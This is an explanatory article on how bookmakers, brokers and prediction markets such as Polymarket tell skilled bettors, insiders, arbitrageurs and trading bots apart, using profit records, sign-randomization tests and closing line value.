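# Identifying skilled players, informed traders and capable AI agents from account behavior

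## What is being detected: skill, private information, loopholes and automation

Detecting skilled players from account behavior means using a customer's activity to judge whether they can beat the prices or opponents on offer. Bookmakers do it to decide how large a bet to take. Casinos do it to find card counters, currency brokers to decide which trades to keep on their own books, and chess and poker sites to catch people who take their moves from software. The question has recently extended to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal without a person directing each one. Such an agent can use an ordinary account. Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, has had a surge in AI bots that forecast outcomes from news and market signals, according to the Anti-Corruption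 Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026).

People in the trade call unwelcome customers "sharp", "toxic", "informed" or "bots". Each label combines things that need different evidence. These things are easier to distinguish once we see who loses money to whom.

### How the businesses earn, and who costs them money

Casinos are the simplest case. In roulette, keno and slot machines, the odds favor the house on every bet and skill can't change them, so over enough bets the house profits whoever is playing. A customer can expect to profit only where their choices change the odds, as in blackjack, or where the casino gives something away, such as a sign-up bonus worth more than the expected loss on the bets needed to collect it.

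A bookmaker sells bets at a price it sets itself, and the price can be wrong. On the standard American football bet, the customer picks a team against a point spread (a handicap that makes either side about equally likely to win the bet), loses 110 if wrong and collects 100 if right. The difference is the bookmaker's commission. Levitt (2002), in *How Do Markets Function?*, writes the bookmaker's expected gross profit per unit bet as

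(2 + v)(f + p − 2fp) − 1

where v is the commission, p the chance that the favorite beats the spread, and f the share of the money on the favorite. If either p or f equals one half, the expression reduces to v/2, or 5% at the usual commission of 0.1. A bookmaker is therefore safe on average if its price is right, and safe if the money is balanced. It gets hurt when the price is off and the money is on the good side. With a favorite that really covers 55% of the time and 80% of the money behind it, the formula gives a loss of about 1.3%.

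Bookmakers often don't balance the money bet on each side of a game, contrary to popular belief. Levitt followed 285 entrants in an online betting contest through the 2001–02 football season, about 20,000 picks, and in almost half of the games at least two thirds of the picks fell on one side. Strumpf (2003), in *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, used the seized records of six operations in and around New York. One of them often won or lost $100,000 in a day on half a million dollars of bets. A bookmaker with unbalanced bets is gambling against its customers, and even a few who know more than it does can cause it serious losses, because their bankrolls grow and they can sell their picks to others.

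A dealer or broker quotes two prices, a higher one at which customers buy and a lower one at which they sell, and earns the difference as long as customers' trades are unrelated to where the price goes next. It loses money to customers who buy just before a rise, a loss called adverse selection. Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2023), in *Detecting Toxic Flow*, call a trade toxic if the client could close it at a profit within a set time. A broker that expects a trade to be toxic can pass it on to the wider market instead of holding it. The label applies to the trade rather than the client, so an uninformed client's trade can turn toxic through a random move in the exchange rate, and a well-informed client's trade can turn out harmless. A broker may still want clients whose trades lose it money, since it may learn enough from those trades to profit elsewhere.

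An exchange such as Polymarket matches customers with each other and typically charges a fee, so it has no direct stake in who wins. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) distinguishes the maker, whose order waits on the exchange, from the taker, who accepts it. A better-informed taker costs the maker money, not the exchange. A poker room that takes a cut of each pot is in much the same position as the exchange. In practice, some traders still act as the bookmaker. Silverman, Popper and Patino's April 2026 Bloomberg analysis, *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, found that automated high-frequency traders now largely fill this role on Polymarket.

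Sportsbooks and Polymarket treat winners differently because their business models differ. Sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who win consistently, but Polymarket does not, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*.

### Better than whom?

A superior actor is an account holder whose expected result against a given counterparty is better than that counterparty assumes in its pricing or matchmaking. For a bettor or trader, the natural measure is the edge, which is the expected profit per unit staked.

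The words "against a given counterparty" matter because the same person, with the same knowledge at the same time, can be a superior actor in one place and an ordinary customer in another. Suppose a bettor correctly judges that a tennis player has a 50% chance of winning. A slow bookmaker still offers decimal odds of 2.10, meaning that a winning stake of 1 returns 2.10, so the bettor's edge is 5%. On a busy exchange, the same bet returns 1.96 after fees, and the edge is minus 2%.

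*Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes an experiment that used bookmakers' pooled odds to estimate the true chances, then bet wherever a single bookmaker's price was too generous. The researchers needed to know more about football than the bookmaker that was out of line, but not more than the market as a whole. A few months after they began betting real money, bookmakers started refusing their bets or limiting them to less than their fixed $50 stake, and they gave up. A bookmaker's restriction is evidence about the combination of a customer and that bookmaker's prices, so it does not transfer to other venues.

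### Four properties under one flag

An account can beat its counterparty for different reasons. One is skill at interpreting public information, such as injury news or weather models. Another is private information, which others cannot get. A third is structural advantage, which means profiting from the platform's rules or mechanics without needing an opinion about the event. Examples include using bonuses, acting faster than others, and arbitrage, such as buying both Yes and No on a contract when the pair costs less than the one dollar that one of them must pay. DL News reported on a study of 86 million Polymarket bets in which arbitrageurs made about $40 million in a year.

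Automation concerns how an account chooses or enters its actions, and an automated account can perform very well or very badly.

A single flag can easily mix up skill, private information, loopholes and automation. The clearest example is a classifier that Gómez-Cram and colleagues built in 2026 for Polymarket's full trading history. Their program replays each account's trades 10,000 times, picking the direction of its bets in each event at random, and labels the account a "skilled winner" if its real profit beats at least 95% of the replays. About 3% of accounts pass. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, points out that these could include a basketball bettor who reacts quickly to injury news, a hurricane modeler, an arbitrageur, a journalist with good contacts, and someone trading on classified intelligence. The test shows that an account's choice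 of side was unusually profitable given the events, sizes and times it chose, but not why.

Labels for automation have a similar weakness. Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor, counts a Polymarket account as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it is active, or makes 1,000 in all. The rule is sensible for studying a market, but it counts a very busy human as a bot and misses a program that trades twice a day. Using it, Della Vedova found that accounts classed as retail traders picked the right outcome more often than the bots did, but still lost tens of millions of dollars because they bought late and at bad prices. Ranking the two groups by profit would therefore have placed the bots first, even though they were worse at predicting outcomes.

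In *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK*, Rhodes (2025) reported data on almost 15 million active accounts with British bookmakers. The data had been collected by the Gambling Commission, the regulator Rhodes then led. Operators had restricted 4.31% of the accounts for commercial reasons. Of the restricted accounts, 46.78% were in lifetime profit, compared with 25.42% of all accounts, so winners were more likely to be restricted. But more than half of the restricted accounts were losing, and the percentages imply that operators had left roughly nine in ten winning accounts unrestricted. Evidently something besides winnings also leads to restrictions. It could be bettors getting good prices, arbitrage, bonus hunting or error, but the published figures do not separate these.

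### Three kinds of evidence

The outcome record lists an account's wins and losses. The decision record lists each choice made on the account, when it was made, and at what price or in what position, whatever the result. The interaction trace records the typing, pointer movement, scrolling, timing and browser signals produced when a person or program entered those choices.

An account's wins and losses can help show whether it has an edge, but usually only after many bets. They are nearly useless for identifying the source of that edge, because a weather model and a leaked memo can produce the same profits.

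The decision record lets an analyst do more, because they can compare each choice with a benchmark, a better judgment that is available later or from a stronger calculator. In chess the benchmark is a computer's preferred move. In betting it can be the last odds before the event starts. The record also tends to show structural advantage, such as when an account buys both sides of a contract within seconds or bets only where one bookmaker's odds differ from the rest. Private information may show in the timing, as when an account takes a large position shortly before news breaks. Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fast and careful reader of public sources will also be early.

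The interaction trace is useful for detecting automation and very little else. A pointer that jumps between buttons without crossing the space between them suggests that a program is controlling it, but doesn't show whether the bet was any good. A trader who openly sends orders through an official programming interface produces no pointer movements at all.

Anyone can read the trades of every Polymarket account, or wallet, from a public ledger, but only the website's operator could see the mouse movements. The ledger does not identify the owners of wallets. One person may use several wallets, and several people may share one, which makes all three kinds of evidence harder to interpret.

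### Hard cases

The distinctions are worth having only if they hold up on awkward customers. Here are six, with the properties each one has.

| Case | Skill with public information | Private information | Structural advantage | Automation | Superior actor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky novice | No | No | No | No | No |
| Skilled bettor whose advantage is below the margin | Yes | No | No | No | Not at that bookmaker |
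| Insider who bets once | Not needed | Yes | No | No | Yes, on that bet |
| Copier of a better trader | Borrowed | No | No | Sometimes | Only if the price is still good |
| Weak bot | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Person clicking a strong AI's advice | The software's | No | No | Of the choice, not the clicks | Yes, if the advice beats the price |

Lucky novices are common. In the Polymarket classification that Nechepurenko discusses, 29% of accounts were in profit without passing the test for skill, and together they took about 69% of the gains. Levitt's contest entrants had results consistent with tossing a fair coin, and an entrant's past results did not predict later ones.

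A skilled bettor can still lose money because of the bookmaker's commission. On 110-to-100 terms, where a bettor risks $110 to win $100, breaking even requires winning 52.4% of bets. Someone who wins 51.5% loses about 1.7 cents per dollar staked, compared with about 4.5 cents for someone who picks by coin toss. The bookmaker still profits from this customer and can keep the account open. At a venue offering 102-to-100 terms, the same picks would earn about 2 cents per dollar, and the same customer would be a superior actor with no change in skill.

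In April 2026 US prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant, with using classified knowledge of the operation that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make about $409,881 on thirteen Polymarket trades within a week. Gómez-Cram and colleagues had examined three suspicious accounts in the Maduro markets, and the leading account's profit matches the figure in the indictment to the dollar. Their skill test classed all three accounts as lucky because it requires repeated decisions, which a single informed bet does not provide.

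They therefore added a separate rule for suspected insiders. It flags an account opened within seven days before an event that trades only on that event, puts in and wins at least $1,000, and then becomes inactive. The rule picks out 1,950 accounts. Nechepurenko objects that it also fits newcomers drawn in by a big news story, people exploiting promotions, and traders who open a new account for each event to protect their privacy.

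How much the objection matters depends on three quantities. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary accounts that a test flags. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to the group being sought. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to that group. Nobody has published the precision for the 1,950 accounts. Insiders are presumably rare, so it could be low even if the rule flags only a small share of ordinary accounts.

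An account that copies other traders is harder to classify. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, built a system that followed selected Polymarket wallets and placed one-dollar orders within five minutes of the original trade. Of its 20 live purchases, 13 cost more than the source had paid, and the account lost about $3. A simulated account gained about $44 on 283 purchases, but a single trade had brought in $56. Twenty small bets are too few to show whether copying is profitable. Copiers may pay more because the first buyer uses up the cheapest offers, leaving the next price for the follower. A benchmark that scored only the side chosen would rate the copier as highly as the original trader, but counting the price paid as well could distinguish them.

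Most bots on Polymarket apparently lose money, so a perfect test for automation there would mostly find losing accounts. In the Bloomberg analysis, the high-volume accounts together gained $131 million, but the majority lost money, and the gain came mostly from 823 accounts that made over $100,000 each.

The opposite case is a person who asks a strong AI what to do and then clicks it. An analyst of the interaction trace would correctly conclude that a human was at the keyboard, and the account is not an AI agent's, since a person carries out every action. Evidence of the AI's help could appear only in the decision record. From that record an analyst could tell that the choices were strong but not where they came from, because a strong human who made the same choices at the same moments would leave the same record. Chess sites have long had this problem, because a player can consult an engine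 on a phone and move the pieces by hand.

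## What wins and losses alone can show

Every operator already has a record of each customer's wins and losses, since it has to know whom to pay. It can use this record without a benchmark or any software on the customer's device. But luck and skill both produce wins, and telling them apart usually takes far more bets than a customer ever makes.

### How many bets it takes

Suppose an account stakes one unit on each of n independent bets. The standard deviation (sd) of its profit on a single bet measures how widely results scatter around their average, and is about 1 for an even-money bet, which wins or loses one unit. The account's average profit per bet varies around its true edge with a standard deviation of sd/√n, which shrinks as bets accumulate.

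The operator draws a line and flags accounts whose average profit lands above it. To flag only 5% of accounts with no edge, it must put the line at 1.645 × sd/√n, because a bell curve leaves 5% of results above that point. An account with a real edge will clear the line 80% of the time only if the edge lies a further 0.842 × sd/√n above it. With z_a and z_b for the two multipliers, the smallest edge the test can catch that reliably is (z_a + z_b) × sd/√n. Solving for n gives

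n = ((z_a + z_b) × sd / edge)²

For a 3% edge on even-money bets, n is (2.487 / 0.03)², or about 6,900 bets. Someone who bets ten times a week would need 13 years to place that many, while a program that makes 500 independent trades a day would need two weeks. Wins and losses can therefore reveal the program's edge much sooner than the same edge in a person.

Because the edge enters as a square, halving it quadruples the number of bets. Long odds also raise the number, since a few large wins then dominate the total. The same formula gives these approximate figures:

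| Edge | Decimal odds of 1.25 | Decimal odds of 2.00 | Decimal odds of 5.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | 62,000 | 249,000 |
| 3% | 1,600 | 6,900 | 28,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 610 | 2,700 |

A bookmaker needs fewer bets if it tests whether a customer picks better than chance, rather than whether the customer can make a profit. When customers stake 110 to win 100, one who picks at random loses about 4.5% per unit staked, so a customer with a 3% edge does 7.5 percentage points better. Telling the two apart takes about 1,000 bets. However, this test also flags customers who pick somewhat better than chance but still lose money, and the bookmaker would want to keep them.

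*Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to investors, using the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. For an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power requires about 31 years of results. The paper treats such figures as optimistic because they assume independent returns without extreme swings, and because traders usually try many strategies before showing anyone the best one.

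The assumption that results are independent fails badly in betting too. Someone who buys ten contracts that all depend on one candidate winning an election has effectively made one bet. If 6,900 bets come in groups of ten that win or lose together, they carry only as much information as 690 independent bets. An account can therefore have placed many bets and still have almost no usable history.

### When few accounts are skilled

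When few accounts are skilled, most of the accounts a test flags can be unskilled, even with a false positive rate of 5%. If 1% of 10,000 accounts are skilled, a test that detects 80% of skilled accounts will flag 80 of the 100. It will also flag 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 accounts. Of the 575 flagged accounts, 80 are skilled, so precision is about 14%.

The operator can reduce false flags by raising the threshold for flagging an account. If it wrongly flags only one unskilled account in a thousand, false flags fall to about 10 and precision rises to 89%. But to still detect 80% of skilled bettors with a 3% edge, the operator needs about 17,000 even-money bets from each, up from 6,900, and few customers will ever place that many.

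*Whether Is Not When* (2026) examined how much 13,241 Polymarket accounts profited from judging when an event would happen. About 1,030 accounts (7.8%) had timing profits that passed a test at the 5% level, and luck alone would produce roughly 660. The paper estimates that between 1.4% and 3.8% of the 13,241 accounts were truly skilled, so at least half of those that passed probably did so by chance. An operator cannot tell from the test which accounts those are.

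### Why past winners slip back

Ranking accounts by profit makes the problem worse. An account's result is its true edge plus its luck. Accounts at the top have usually had plenty of good luck, and only their edge carries over to the next period.

Suppose customers' true edges average −4% and vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. After 500 even-money bets, luck alone scatters their results with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. The best estimate of a customer's true edge moves from the average toward the observed result by the fraction

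(variance of true edges) / (variance of true edges + variance of luck)

which here is 4 / (4 + 20), or one sixth. A customer who has made 10% per unit staked is 14 points above the average. One sixth of that is 2.3 points, so the best guess of this customer's edge is −1.7%. The bookmaker should expect to win its money back.

Only 12% of Polymarket's biggest winners did better than a benchmark of random choices in a 2026 study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, according to The Jerusalem Post. About 60% of the accounts that the researchers labeled lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

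Researchers can get around this problem by choosing the winners in one period and measuring them in another. *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean, 2014) did this with the records of day traders in Taiwan from 1992 to 2006. It ranked the traders by their returns in one year and followed them through the next. The top 500 then earned 0.379% a day after fees, while those at the bottom lost 0.289% a day. Luck in the first year can't explain a gap in the second. But fewer than 1% of day traders could reliably beat their costs, and the study needed the records of an entire national market to find them.

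### The sign-randomization test

*Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung, 2026) tests for skilled winners on Polymarket. Its data cover 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion in trading from 2023 to 2025. Many of those markets concern the same event. For example, one election may have a separate contract for each candidate.

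The test, as Nechepurenko describes it, compares each account's actual profit with the profits of randomized copies of the account. Each copy keeps the same events and markets and the same size, price and time for every trade. For each event, the researchers randomly either leave the account's trades as they were or reverse them all, so that purchases become sales. They flip all trades within an event together because someone who bought "Trump wins" and sold "Harris wins" was expressing one opinion, and flipping the two trades separately would count it twice. They generate 10,000 copies this way and record how often a copy made at least as much profit as the real account. If fewer than 5% did, the account counts as a skilled winner.

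An account that bets $100 on each of ten events at 50 cents a contract gains or loses $100 on each. If it is right eight times, 5.5% of the random copies will match or beat it, so it narrowly fails the test. If it is right nine times, only 1.1% will, so it passes.

An account that made $9,000 on one longshot and lost $100 on each of nine other events would be far more profitable than the first account. But half of its random copies would keep the longshot win, and all of those would do at least as well as the real account, so it would score 50%, far from a pass. The method therefore filters out the jackpot winners who fill the top of a profit ranking.

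The test sorted accounts as follows:

| Label | Share of accounts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winner | 3.14% | Profit beat at least 95% of random copies |
| Market maker | 0.1% | Earned money by offering prices to others |
| Lucky winner | 29.0% | In profit, but within the range of chance |
| Unlucky loser | 61.4% | At a loss, but within the range of chance |
| Unskilled loser | 6.4% | Did worse than at least 95% of random copies |

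The 3.14% may well understate the share of skilled accounts among those with enough history to judge. It corresponds to 54,477 accounts, which implies a base of about 1.73 million, or practically everyone on the platform. Yet Nechepurenko also says the main analysis covers only accounts that traded in at least ten events. If the base is everyone, it includes many accounts that could never have passed. An account with one event has only two possible copies, so its score cannot fall below 50%, and an account needs at least five events to score below 5%.

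The number of accounts classed as skilled winners doesn't prove that any of them had skill, because a test at the 5% level can flag up to 5% of accounts that have none. Persistence is better evidence of skill. The researchers split the events at random into two sets and ran the test on each, and 44% of the accounts that passed on the first set also passed on the second.

If all of those accounts had merely been lucky the first time, only about 5% should have passed again. Suppose instead that a share s of them had real skill and always passed the second test, while the rest passed 5% of the time. Then s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.44, so s is about 41%. Skilled accounts will sometimes fail, so the true share must be higher than 41%. That is much higher than the 14% in the earlier example, but lucky accounts could still be a large minority, or even a majority, of those that passed once.

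For comparison, Nechepurenko cites studies of mutual funds in which roughly 10% of the managers classed as skilled were still classed as skilled when tested again. The two figures may not measure the same thing. A random split puts events from the same months into both sets, so it shows that an account did well across many events, but not that it would keep doing well the next year. An account could also pass because of one lucky theme. Someone who backed Republicans in dozens of races in 2024 would have winning events in both halves. The Taiwanese study used a harder test by looking at the following year. *Whether Is Not When* also tested a later period, and found that 22.5% of the accounts with significant timing profits were significant again, against 9.0% of the other accounts. Skill persists in that comparison too, but most of the accounts that first looked skilled did not pass again.

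Skilled winners and market makers together took only a little over 30% of the gains, although Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, describes the majority's losses as funding an informed minority. Accounts in the combined group of skilled winners and market makers earned on average about four times as much as lucky winners, but an operator that looked only for accounts in profit would find about nine lucky ones for every skilled one.

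### What passing the test leaves open

Nechepurenko, who has developed a complementary method that scores markets instead of accounts, accepts the statistics but questions what people might infer from them. Passing the test does not show whether an account's information was private, let alone whether using it was illegal.

The test also adds up profits over everything the account traded, so it doesn't show which kinds of market the account was skilled in. This is a serious gap on Polymarket, where sports made up 35% of trading volume in the study, politics 36% and cryptocurrency 19%. Trading profitably in each category takes largely different knowledge. When Nechepurenko wrote, Gómez-Cram and colleagues had not published separate results for each category or released the account labels or the code. Anyone could in principle repeat the work from Polymarket's public ledger, but until someone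 does, nobody can check the labels against known cases.

An account can pass even if the trader has no opinion about the outcome. An arbitrageur might buy Yes at 48 cents and No at 48 cents, then collect a dollar whichever wins, earning 4 cents per pair. Reversing both trades turns that gain into a 4-cent loss. After ten such events, only one of the 1,024 possible patterns of reversals, the one that reverses nothing, does as well as the real account, so the arbitrageur gets an almost perfect score. "Skilled" here means "consistently on the profitable side of its own trades", which can result from a structural advantage as easily as from good forecasting.

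Disputes over a contract's wording cause another kind of error. If the public thinks an event has happened but the rules require something more specific, the price can be badly wrong for reasons that have little to do with the event. Nechepurenko warns that the wording can then make accounts look skilled or unskilled, depending on which side they took.

How much these objections matter depends on what the operator wants to know. A bookmaker deciding whether to keep taking someone's bets may not care where the bettor's edge comes from, but an exchange investigating possible insiders mainly needs to know that. The exchange also needs a separate screen for insiders who bet only once.

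### Picking the "smart money"

Many traders want to find skilled accounts to copy. Commercial trackers typically rank wallets by past profit and win rate, and call the leaders "smart money". Copying the leaders is tempting on Polymarket because profits are so concentrated. Jia and Sun estimated that, of 1.54 million wallets, the most profitable 1% made 89.2% of all gains, while 68.7% lost money.

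Jia and Sun's own definition is stricter than a ranking. Within one sector, such as sports or politics, a wallet must have bet on at least 20 settled events in the past 180 days and 10 in the past 90. It must have picked the right side at least 65% of the time over the 180 days and 60% over the 90. In both periods, it must have made a profit, with total gains at least 1.2 times total losses. The definition also limits inactivity and trading on both sides of an event, which removes many arbitrageurs.

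Luck alone can meet these conditions, because 20 events are very few. A wallet whose bets are chosen by coin toss on 20 even-money contracts, all settled within the past 90 days, has a 13% chance of getting at least 13 right, which is enough to meet the conditions on accuracy and profit. A wallet that buys an equal number of fairly priced 90-cent contracts on each of 20 events has a 27% chance of winning exactly 19, which also meets them. A screen like this will always find candidates among hundreds of thousands of wallets.

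The second wallet shows why win rate is a poor measure of skill. Anyone can get a high win rate by buying near-certainties, and a trader with a low win rate can still profit by getting good prices. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports, for example, that the bots in Della Vedova's study earned $133 million in total while picking the right side only about half the time.

Jia and Sun recognize that their thresholds don't establish skill, so they add a statistical test that can give each bet its own probability of winning. They also correct for testing many wallets at once by requiring stronger evidence from each wallet as the number of tests grows. They tried the procedure on simulated wallets whose true skill they knew, running 2,000 simulations for each setting. When the test correctly treated related bets as a group, between 0.4% and 0.6% of its discoveries were false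 on average. When it treated related bets as independent, the figure was between 12.5% and 39.4%, even though the correction for multiple testing was applied in both cases. The low error rates also depend on the analyst knowing which bets are related. The simulations supply that information, but on a real exchange someone has to decide, for example, whether a contract on interest rates is related to one on the next election.

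The researchers then checked whether success lasted in 1,101 candidate wallets, using about three week-to-week comparisons for each. A wallet that had made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next, compared with one that hadn't. But some wallets had a profit of exactly zero in the first week. Many of these were presumably idle, and idle wallets are easy to predict. Excluding all the zero-profit wallets weakened the result considerably. Given a randomly chosen wallet that would profit and one that wouldn't, the model that used past profit and trading activity scored the profitable one higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the zero-profit wallets, that figure fell below 58%.

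That is a small advantage over a short period. The comparison also included only wallets that had already looked promising, so it can't show whether the selected wallets did better than the ones the researchers passed over.

Recent profits can hide larger long-term losses. To be followed by Jia and Sun's copying system, a wallet needed a recent profit in its sector but did not have to meet the full definition of smart money. All ten of the wallets they list as examples were in profit over the past month, but four had lost money in that sector over their whole history. One soccer bettor was up $35,000 for the month and down about $2.2 million overall.

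### A wallet is not a person

All these calculations treat an account as the full record of one decision-maker, but a Polymarket wallet may not be. A shared wallet can average a good trader's results with a bad one's. If a trader splits bets across several wallets, a test on any one of them has less statistical power. For example, if a bettor with a 3% edge spreads 6,900 even-money bets over ten wallets, a test at the 5% level has only about a one-in-five chance of flagging each wallet.

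A single wallet's record can also misrepresent its owner's profit. Someone may hold opposite positions in two wallets, so that one shows a gain and the other an equal loss. Traders can also create artificial activity by trading with themselves or with partners. In the data behind *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, 17.7% of 2.48 million wallets concentrated their trading on very few counterparties, a possible sign of such activity. Those wallets accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent. The data records completed trades but misses some transfers of contracts between wallets, so a wallet can appear to sell something it never bought, and its true profit may depend on what another wallet paid.

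## Bookmakers: scoring bets against the closing price

A bookmaker can score a bet before the result is known by comparing the odds the customer took with the closing odds, the last odds offered before the event starts. Leaving out the result removes most of the luck that makes profit a slow test of skill.

### Why the last odds serve as a benchmark

Bookmakers often post odds days before a match and keep changing them until it starts, as they hear about injuries, lineups and the weather. They also learn from their customers, because a run of confident bets on one side suggests that the price is wrong. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) points out that closing odds are harder to beat than opening odds because they already include information that traders have brought in.

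In *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, Lisandro Kaunitz, Shenjun Zhong and Javier Kreiner compared closing odds with the results of 479,440 soccer games. For each possible result, they averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers and took the inverse, so average odds of 2.00 became an implied probability of 50%. They sorted these probabilities into narrow groups and counted how often the result in each group occurred. For home wins, the actual frequency was almost exactly the implied probability minus 3.4 percentage points across the whole range. A home team at average odds of 2.00 won about 46.8% of the time. The gap is the bookmakers' margin, the amount by which they adjust prices in their own favor.

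Closing odds in soccer are right on average once the bookmaker's margin is removed. They can still be wrong about a particular match, and a bettor who knows which odds are wrong can beat the closing price.

The evidence is weaker in some other sports. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no statistically significant difference between how well opening and closing lines predicted American football results. The line moved by two points or more in only about 10% of games, so there were few chances to detect a difference. If closing prices were no better than opening prices, a bettor whose odds later shortened would just have been lucky, and scoring customers against the closing price would be pointless.

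### The formula

Closing line value (CLV) is the percentage by which the odds taken beat the closing odds:

CLV = (odds taken / closing odds) − 1

Suppose a customer backs a team at 2.10 and the odds close at 2.00. The closing line value (CLV) is 2.10/2.00 − 1, or 5%. If the odds had risen to 2.25 instead, the CLV would have been −6.7%. The CLV is the same whether the team wins or loses.

A CLV of 5% is the same as an edge of 5% only if the closing odds are fair, which here means that the team has exactly a 50% chance. Closing odds normally contain a margin. If m is the average loss per unit on bets placed at the closing odds, then

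edge = (1 + CLV) × (1 − m) − 1

With a margin of 4.5%, the customer who took 2.10 has an edge of only about 0.3%. A customer needs a CLV of about 4.7% to break even. An analyst can account for the margin by removing it from the closing odds, then comparing the odds taken with the resulting fair odds.

### Why CLV is faster than profit

If a bettor's odds beat the fair closing odds by 2% on average, and the closing prices are right, the bettor's edge is also 2%. An operator could look for that edge in either the bettor's wins and losses or the comparison with closing odds.

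Profit on an even-money bet varies with a standard deviation of about 100% of the stake. CLV varies much less. One bet might score 5%, the next −3% and the one after that 1%. If the standard deviation is 5%, the sample-size formula used earlier for profit gives

(2.487 × 5 / 2)² ≈ 39 bets

for CLV, and

(2.487 × 100 / 2)² ≈ 15,500 bets

for profit. Someone who bets ten times a week would place the 39 bets within a month and the 15,500 in about 30 years.

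The 5% figure is only an illustration. If CLV varied by 10% from bet to bet, the operator would need about 155 bets, still 1% of the number needed when judging bettors by profit.

Because scoring by CLV requires fewer bets, an operator can use a stricter threshold to reduce false accusations. To flag only one ordinary account in a thousand, instead of one in twenty, it would need about 97 bets scored by CLV or 39,000 scored by profit. Few customers will ever place 39,000 bets, while a regular customer may place 97 in a season.

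All of these numbers depend on the closing price being unbiased and, as with profit, on the bets being independent. A customer who hears early that a star player is injured may bet on the opposing team to win, on the same team against the point spread, and on a low total score, and get three good scores from one piece of information.

### Whelan's test on basketball

Many American bettors treat positive CLV as a guarantee of long-term profit. The economist Karl Whelan tested this belief in *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, using moneylines (bets on which team will win outright) for 3,670 NBA basketball games over three seasons. He collected several bookmakers' odds at six times, from a day before each game to ten minutes before it, and used the median of their final odds as the closing price.

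Whelan treated every quoted price as a bet, sorted the bets into ten equal groups from the worst CLV to the best, and calculated what each group would have earned. About half of the bets had positive CLV, which put them in the top five groups, but the lowest three of those groups made no profit. The second-highest group had an average CLV of 5% and returned only 0.2%, while the top group returned 11.4%.

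The sportsbooks' margin accounts for this. Whelan puts it at 4.5%. With that margin, the formula above predicts a return of about 0.3% for a CLV of 5%, close to the 0.2% observed.

The test shows that positive CLV does not prove a bettor will profit, but the same data support the closing price as a benchmark. Price changes in the last 24 hours before a game reflected real information. Among the odds quoted a day early, the tenth with the best CLV made 16% and the tenth with the worst lost 25%. If the price changes had been meaningless, both groups would have lost about 4.5%.

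Whelan's sample included every price on offer, with no selection by bettors, and half of the bets had positive CLV. A single positive score is therefore no evidence of skill. But an account that chose prices at random wouldn't average well above zero over many bets, and Whelan accepts that a market that keeps moving in a bettor's direction may indicate skill.

A bettor who averages a 2% CLV on NBA games, measured against the ordinary closing odds, would stand out from a random bettor after a few dozen bets but still lose about 2.6% of their stakes. A bookmaker that wants to restrict only the customers who will cost it money should therefore restrict those whose CLV is above the break-even point of 4.7%, rather than above zero.

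### CLV without skill, and skill without CLV

Some bettors get positive CLV by betting on outcomes whose odds tend to shorten. According to Whelan, the easiest way to do this in college basketball is to back heavy underdogs early. The closing odds on those teams are so poor that even a large CLV doesn't make the bets profitable. A bookmaker could correct for this by comparing each customer's CLV with that of others who bet on the same kind of team at the same stage, instead of with zero.

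Customers can also move the price themselves. If a bookmaker cuts its odds from 2.10 to 2.00 because of one large bet, that bet gets a CLV of 5% even if it was a bad bet. The problem is worst in small markets and among people who follow the same tips. In *Cats, Mice, Handicappers, Touts, And Sportsbooks* (Edelstein, 2025), Adam Levitan, co-founder of a service that sells betting picks, says subscribers usually have one to ten seconds to act before the odds change. The quickest subscribers will have excellent CLV, but it will reflect the tipster's skill if the tips are good, and only the effect of later bets on the odds if they are bad.

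The choice of closing price matters too. A slow bookmaker may leave its odds at 2.10 until the match starts, although every competitor has moved to 1.90. A customer who takes 2.10 has a CLV of zero against the slow bookmaker's own closing odds and about 10.5% against the competitors' odds. The second figure is the useful one, but it shows only that the customer noticed an outdated price, and they may know nothing about the sport.

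Someone with private information can have a large edge and no CLV. The closing price reflects an insider's information only if other people learn it or the bookmaker reacts to the insider's bets. A person who knows that a player intends to lose and bets a modest amount just before the start may not move the odds. Anyone who bets in the final minute will have a CLV close to zero, however good the bet. Bets placed during a match have no closing price, so a bookmaker needs another benchmark, such as the odds a few seconds later.

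### What else bookmakers look at

Bookmakers rarely explain how they pick out unwelcome customers. A partial account came out in September 2024, when Massachusetts's gambling regulator questioned the state's licensed sportsbooks about betting limits. According to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), BetMGM's representatives said the company weighs many factors and has no fixed definition of the customers it is looking for. They said it looks for recognizable betting patterns and doesn't rely on results alone.

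Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Operators Discuss When They Limit Bettors* lists some of the patterns. BetMGM looks for people who exploit pricing errors, abuse bonuses, bet as part of a syndicate, stake inconsistent amounts, or prefer volatile markets with little money in them. Caesars watches for bots, shared accounts and suspicious locations.

Small markets are on the list because a bookmaker has less information about how many rebounds a reserve player will get than about who will win the game. It may offer thousands of such bets in a week, and Levitan's service checks them all and picks the 20 or 30 that the bookmaker has priced worst. But an ordinary fan of the reserve player may bet on the same markets.

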